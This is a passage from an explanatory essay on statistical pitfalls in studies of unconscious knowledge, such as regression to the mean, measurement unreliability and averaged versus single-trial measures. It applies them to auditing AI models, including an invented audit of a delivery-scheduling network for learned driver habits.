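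The effect would be faint even if someone definitely recognised two of 12 repeated arrangements and guessed about everything else. On average, this person would say "old" to seven of the repeated arrangements (the two familiar ones and half of the other ten) and to six of 12 new ones. The difference is one answer, but guessing alone makes it vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.5 + 3} \approx 2.3$ answers, so the effect is about 0.43 standard deviations.

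The estimate of 0.31 may be too high, because researchers often left out the figures when a result wasn't significant. But when Vadillo and colleagues removed every significant test, the rest still averaged 0.16. They concluded that the learning in these experiments was conscious, which goes further than the evidence. An average above zero shows that some people recognised something, but not that this recognition made them search faster.

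### Selecting the "unaware" afterwards

When a group is aware on average, some researchers set aside the people who scored above chance on the awareness test and analyse the rest. If the rest still perform well, the researchers conclude that these people learned unconsciously. Shanks (2016) shows in *Regressive research* that this procedure can produce the same result when nobody has any unconscious knowledge.

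Every test score combines what a person knows with some luck. People with the lowest scores tend to have had bad luck as well as little knowledge, so they will usually do better if they take the test again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A simulation with nine imaginary people is small enough to work by hand. Each person has 1, 2 or 3 units of knowledge about the repeated arrangements, and each unit makes their responses 50 milliseconds faster. The awareness test measures the same knowledge, but luck raises or lowers each score by up to two points. A score of zero is chance level.

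| Knowledge | Awareness score with bad luck (−2) | With no luck (0) | With good luck (+2) | Faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −1 | 1 | 3 | 50 ms |
| 2 units | 0 | 2 | 4 | 100 ms |
| 3 units | 1 | 3 | 5 | 150 ms |

Only two people score zero or less, with scores of −1 and 0. They are faster by 75 milliseconds on average, so a researcher who selected them would report unconscious learning. But both have knowledge that the awareness test measures, and their scores missed it only because of bad luck. If they took the test many more times, with new luck each time, their average score would be 1.5 instead of −0.5.

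The size of the effect depends on the correlation $r$ between the two measures. If $z$ is the distance from the group's average in standard deviations, the expected performance of the selected people is

$$z_{\text{performance}} = r \times z_{\text{awareness}}.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.45 and the two people's awareness scores average 1.37 standard deviations below the group's, so their performance should be about 0.61 standard deviations below average. One standard deviation is 41 milliseconds, so the formula predicts a score 25 milliseconds below the group average of 100, which matches the table. A researcher who has already selected people in this way can use the formula to check whether those people did better than regression alone would predict.

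Shanks also tested the idea on real data from 40 people. After a contextual cueing experiment, they saw the repeated arrangements with an L in place of the T, and had to say which quarter of the screen the T had been in. In the first half of this test, 14 people scored at or below chance (25%), though they had found the T 116 milliseconds faster in repeated arrangements than in new ones during the experiment. In the second half, nine of the 14 improved, two got worse, and their average rose by eight percentage points, so most of them apparently had some awareness of the repeated arrangements.

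The remedy is to use one half of an awareness test to select people and the other half to measure their awareness. Researchers disagree about whether to go further. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, want to keep selection but test its results against simulated data in which every "unaware" person who shows an effect is an aware person misclassified by chance. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, want researchers to stop selecting trials that people rate as invisible. Their data show that people can give the lowest visibility rating under conditions where they discriminate the stimulus well, so the rating partly reflects a response criterion. They note that 97% of Stockart and colleagues' group recommended checking for misclassification, but they don't think a check is enough.

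An auditor makes the same mistake by questioning a model on hundreds of topics, keeping only those it failed to report on, and then showing that the model uses its knowledge of them. Some of the failures will have happened by chance, as in the word-naming experiment by Xia and colleagues, so the auditor should ask new report questions about the selected topics before claiming a dissociation.

### Correlations between unreliable scores

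Researchers sometimes argue that awareness can't be driving performance because the people who are more aware don't perform better. Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues (2021) examined an example in *Correlation analysis to investigate unconscious mental processes*. In two experiments by Salvador and colleagues, people saw briefly flashed shapes that signaled whether to recall a memory or suppress it. Their ability to identify the shapes correlated at only −0.09 with how well they suppressed the memories.

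A test can't correlate well with another test if it doesn't correlate with itself. Reliability measures this self-agreement, for instance by comparing people's scores on the odd and even questions. If random error is the only problem, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

*The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* reports a reliability of 0.15 for the awareness test and 0.65 for memory suppression. Even a perfect correlation between awareness and suppression would therefore have been observed as only about 0.31. The experiments also had only 74 participants, and after correction for unreliability, the 95% interval for the true correlation ran from −1.00 to 0.47. They could rule out a strong positive relation but not a moderate one.

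*Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes* (Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in contextual cueing. Across more than 1,400 people, reliability was slightly below 0.5 for the search task and ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 for the awareness tests. The average correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting for unreliability raised it to 0.10, with an interval that reached 0.225.

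The researchers argue that we should expect very low correlations even if awareness and performance are perfectly related underneath. The formula alone doesn't support this, because with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a perfect relation should produce an observed correlation of 0.39, ten times what they found. Their argument also relies on a model of how people do the tasks, and is only as good as that model. The data seem to be evidence against a strong relation, but they are compatible with a weak one.

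Low reliability can also mean that people are unaware. Yaron and colleagues found that only four of the 18 awareness measures they examined reached a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum. But if everyone in an experiment is guessing, their scores differ only by luck, so scores on the odd-numbered questions can't predict scores on the even-numbered ones, however good the test is. Researchers therefore can't tell from low reliability alone whether the test is bad or the group is unaware. To find out, they have to give the same test to people who are known to have the information.

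### Averages compared with single answers

A dissociation can also be an artefact of how researchers analyse the two tests. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, but weights within each sex have a standard deviation of about 400 grams. Someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time, which looks close to chance.

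Now suppose the same person just reads out the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, and a researcher averages each group. The standard error of the difference is $400 \times \sqrt{2/3000} \approx 10$ grams, so a difference of 100 grams is unmistakable. The readings and the guesses came from the same scale, but the researcher might conclude that the readings contain information that the guesses lack.

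Many studies average thousands of reaction times to show that a hidden stimulus had an effect, but judge awareness by how often people can identify the stimulus on a single trial. To compare the two fairly, Meyen and colleagues turn each reaction time into a guess. If people tend to respond faster when a hidden arrow points the same way as a visible one, every response faster than the median counts as a guess that the arrows matched. The researcher can then calculate a $d'$ for these guesses and compare it with the $d'$ of people's own answers.

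In a 2014 study by ten Brinke and colleagues, people could tell liars from truth-tellers only 49.6% of the time, but briefly shown pictures of the same speakers affected how fast they responded to words such as "deceitful". The researchers concluded that people detect lies better unconsciously. When others used the reaction times to guess who was lying, they were right 50.6% of the time, which was not significantly better than people's own answers. *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition* (Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison for 20 contextual cueing studies. None provided consistent evidence that search times carried more information than people's answers.

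The fair comparison doesn't always remove the effect. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested six people over five or six sessions each, plus a preliminary one. They each did more than 3,000 trials identifying a hidden arrow and more than 3,000 responding to the visible arrow that followed it. Each person's reaction times carried more information about the hidden arrow than their answers did at one or more of the delays between the arrows. At some of these delays, three people also identified the hidden arrow at chance. The researchers acknowledge that this implies unconscious processing only if the identification task was at least as sensitive as the reaction-time task, which is the assumption the sensitivity criterion addresses.

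An auditor could make the baby-weight mistake by averaging a model's probabilities over 10,000 prompts and comparing the result with its yes-or-no answers to single questions. A fair comparison would use the probabilities to make one guess per prompt, then count how many guesses are right.

### Evidence that an effect is absent

A tester can use an equivalence test to show that a subject lacks some knowledge. A score that isn't significantly above chance doesn't show this. The tester decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the results are inconsistent with an effect that large. If 55% correct is the lowest score that would matter on a two-choice test, the tester has to show that the true score is below 55%.

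A Bayes factor compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. If a subject gets $k$ out of $n$ two-choice questions right, the Bayes factor in favour of guessing over a true accuracy of 55% is

$$BF = \frac{0.5^{\,n}}{0.55^{\,k} \times 0.45^{\,n-k}}.$$

For ten right out of 20, this comes to 1.1, so the result is about equally probable either way. For 308 out of 616, which is also exactly 50%, it is 22. By the usual convention, 10 or more is strong evidence, so the longer test strongly supports guessing.

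A Bayes factor also depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the tester compares guessing with a true accuracy of 75%, ten correct answers out of 20 give a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of guessing. The short test is good evidence that the subject doesn't know most of the answers, but no evidence about faint knowledge. Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for their 96 awareness tests, using a standard alternative that allows for effects of many sizes. Most favoured a lack of awareness, but none strongly.

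Neither method shows whether the subject understood the task or whether the test was working. That requires a positive control, a case where the knowledge is certainly present and the test should detect it. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues included trials with a long delay between the arrows, so that the hidden arrow was easy to see. Before the main experiment, people had to get ten of these trials right in a row. When someone later scored at chance on the hard trials, the researchers knew that this person could do the task.

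### Auditing a delivery scheduler

The following audit is invented. A national delivery firm has trained a neural network on three years of delivery records to assign orders to its drivers. The network takes in each day's orders, the date, and the names of the drivers on duty, and outputs a timetable. The records contain nothing about the drivers' private lives, but many drivers regularly finish early on a particular weekday to collect a child or attend a religious service. Their union wants to know whether the network has learned these habits, since its timetables might then treat drivers differently because of their religion or family.

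The network has no language, so the auditor has to use a performance test. To meet the information criterion, the auditor first states exactly what the network might have learned. The auditor chooses "the weekday on which each driver usually finishes early", because "the habits of the staff" is too vague. The auditor then identifies each driver's early day from payroll clock-out times, which the network never saw.

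The auditor then builds a pair of cases for each driver with the same orders and colleagues. One case is dated on the driver's early day and the other on a different weekday. The auditor marks the pair as right if the network assigns the driver fewer deliveries after 4 p.m. on the early day, marks it as wrong if the network assigns more, and decides ties by coin toss.

Weekdays also differ in traffic, so the network might give everyone fewer late deliveries on Tuesdays. To cancel this out, the auditor pairs each driver who finishes early on Tuesdays with one who finishes early on Thursdays, and tests both drivers on both days. A network that has learned only the Tuesday traffic pattern will be right about one driver and wrong about the other, for a score of 50%.

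The auditor trains two more networks in the same way as the firm's. The control network learns from records in which the auditor has shuffled the drivers' names within each day. Orders and traffic still vary by weekday, but the names are no longer linked to any habits, so this network should score 50%. If it scores higher, the cases contain another clue to the answers.

The other network is the positive control. The auditor starts with the shuffled records, invents an early day for every driver, and reassigns some of the driver's late deliveries on that day to colleagues. The auditor then uses the invented days to test this network. The planted habits should be no stronger than the real ones, because a test that finds strong habits might still miss weak ones.

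### The number of drivers to test

The auditor and the union agree that a score of 55% would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 616$$

drivers, with one pair of cases each. The number 1.645 sets the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection. Detecting 60% would take only about 150 drivers, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample.

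With 616 drivers, 329 or more right answers would be significantly above chance, and 317 or fewer would rule out a true score of 55%. A count from 318 to 328 would do neither. The auditor also needs to compare the firm's network with the control network. Because both scores vary randomly, the auditor needs about 1,230 drivers per network for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

The auditor therefore tests 1,240. This also leaves no inconclusive scores, since 650 or more right answers now beat chance and 652 or fewer rule out 55% accuracy.

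### What each result would mean

| Firm's network | Control network | Network with planted habits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 50% | 66% | The timetables reflect drivers' early days |
| 58% | 57% | 66% | The cases give the answers away, and the auditor has to rebuild them |
| 50% | 50% | 66% | Any effect of early days on the timetables is too small to matter by the agreed standard |
| 50% | 50% | 51% | The test can't detect habits of this strength, so the audit is inconclusive |
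| 42% | 50% | 66% | The network has the information, but gives drivers more late deliveries on their early days |

In the first row, the firm's network beats the control network by eight points, with a standard error of two points. The auditor has to test this difference directly. It isn't enough to show that one network is significantly above chance and the other isn't, because 651 right answers would be significant and 647 would not, though the two scores are almost the same.

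A score of 58% wouldn't show that the network represents anything about religion or childcare. It may not have learned the drivers' own habits either, because if human dispatchers used to spare certain drivers on certain days, the network could have learned what the dispatchers did. The union would have reason to object in either case, but the firm would need to know the source to fix the problem. The firm could look for the source by changing the training records and retraining the network, or by using ablation to find the parts that respond to a driver's early day.

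The 50% in the third row wouldn't show that the network had learned no other habits, such as which drivers take long lunches. To test for another habit, the auditor would have to specify it and build new pairs. The result would also be an average over all the drivers. If the network had learned the early days of 60 drivers perfectly and guessed about the other 1,180, its expected score would be about 52%, which the auditor would probably count as too small to matter, though it might matter to those 60 drivers. To look for such a group, the auditor could test every driver on one set of orders, pick out those for whom the network scored well, and test them again on new orders. The second test is needed because many of the high scores would be due to chance and would tend to fall back toward 50% on the new orders, through regression to the mean.

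### Software in place of people

Some difficulties in human experiments disappear when the subject is software. Nartker and colleagues could give each person only one trial with an unexpected shape, whereas an auditor can reset a model after every question so no question affects the next. The delivery network also doesn't get tired or give up on difficult cases. Planting knowledge is much easier too, because an auditor can train a second copy of the network with one extra habit, which a psychologist can't do with a volunteer.

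Being able to ask a model many questions easily also creates problems. With 100,000 independent items, a score of 50.5% is significantly above chance but may not matter in practice. This is why the auditor and the union settled on 55% before the test. An auditor may also be tempted to try several report tests and publish the one that the model fails. If a model can report something and each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting this, the chance that at least one will miss it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

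An auditor who keeps adding items and checking for significance will eventually get a false alarm. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues avoided this by using Bayes factors with a stopping rule set in advance. They kept testing each person until they had a Bayes factor of at least 10, for or against an effect, at four or more of the six short delays in both tasks. An auditor can test a model the same way at far less expense.

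More items don't always provide more information. Suppose the firm had only 155 drivers, and the auditor tested each of them on eight different afternoons. That is also 1,240 items, but if the network happens to favour Tuesdays for one driver, it may do so on all eight afternoons. When each group contains $m$ items whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

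With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,240 items provide only as much information as 400 independent ones. The chance of detecting a true score of 55% would then fall from about 97% to 64%, and an auditor who treated all 1,240 items as independent would be overconfident in any result.

The auditor has also tested only one trained network. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that reaction times followed much the same pattern in all six people, but their ability to identify the hidden arrow varied widely. Networks trained on the same records from different random starts may also differ. This variation doesn't affect an audit of the one network the firm uses, but the firm may retrain it every month and want to claim that its training method is safe. The sample size for that claim is the number of trained networks, not the number of drivers. If the auditor tested five networks and found no sign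 of drivers' habits in any of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of such networks that learn the habits would still be 45%.
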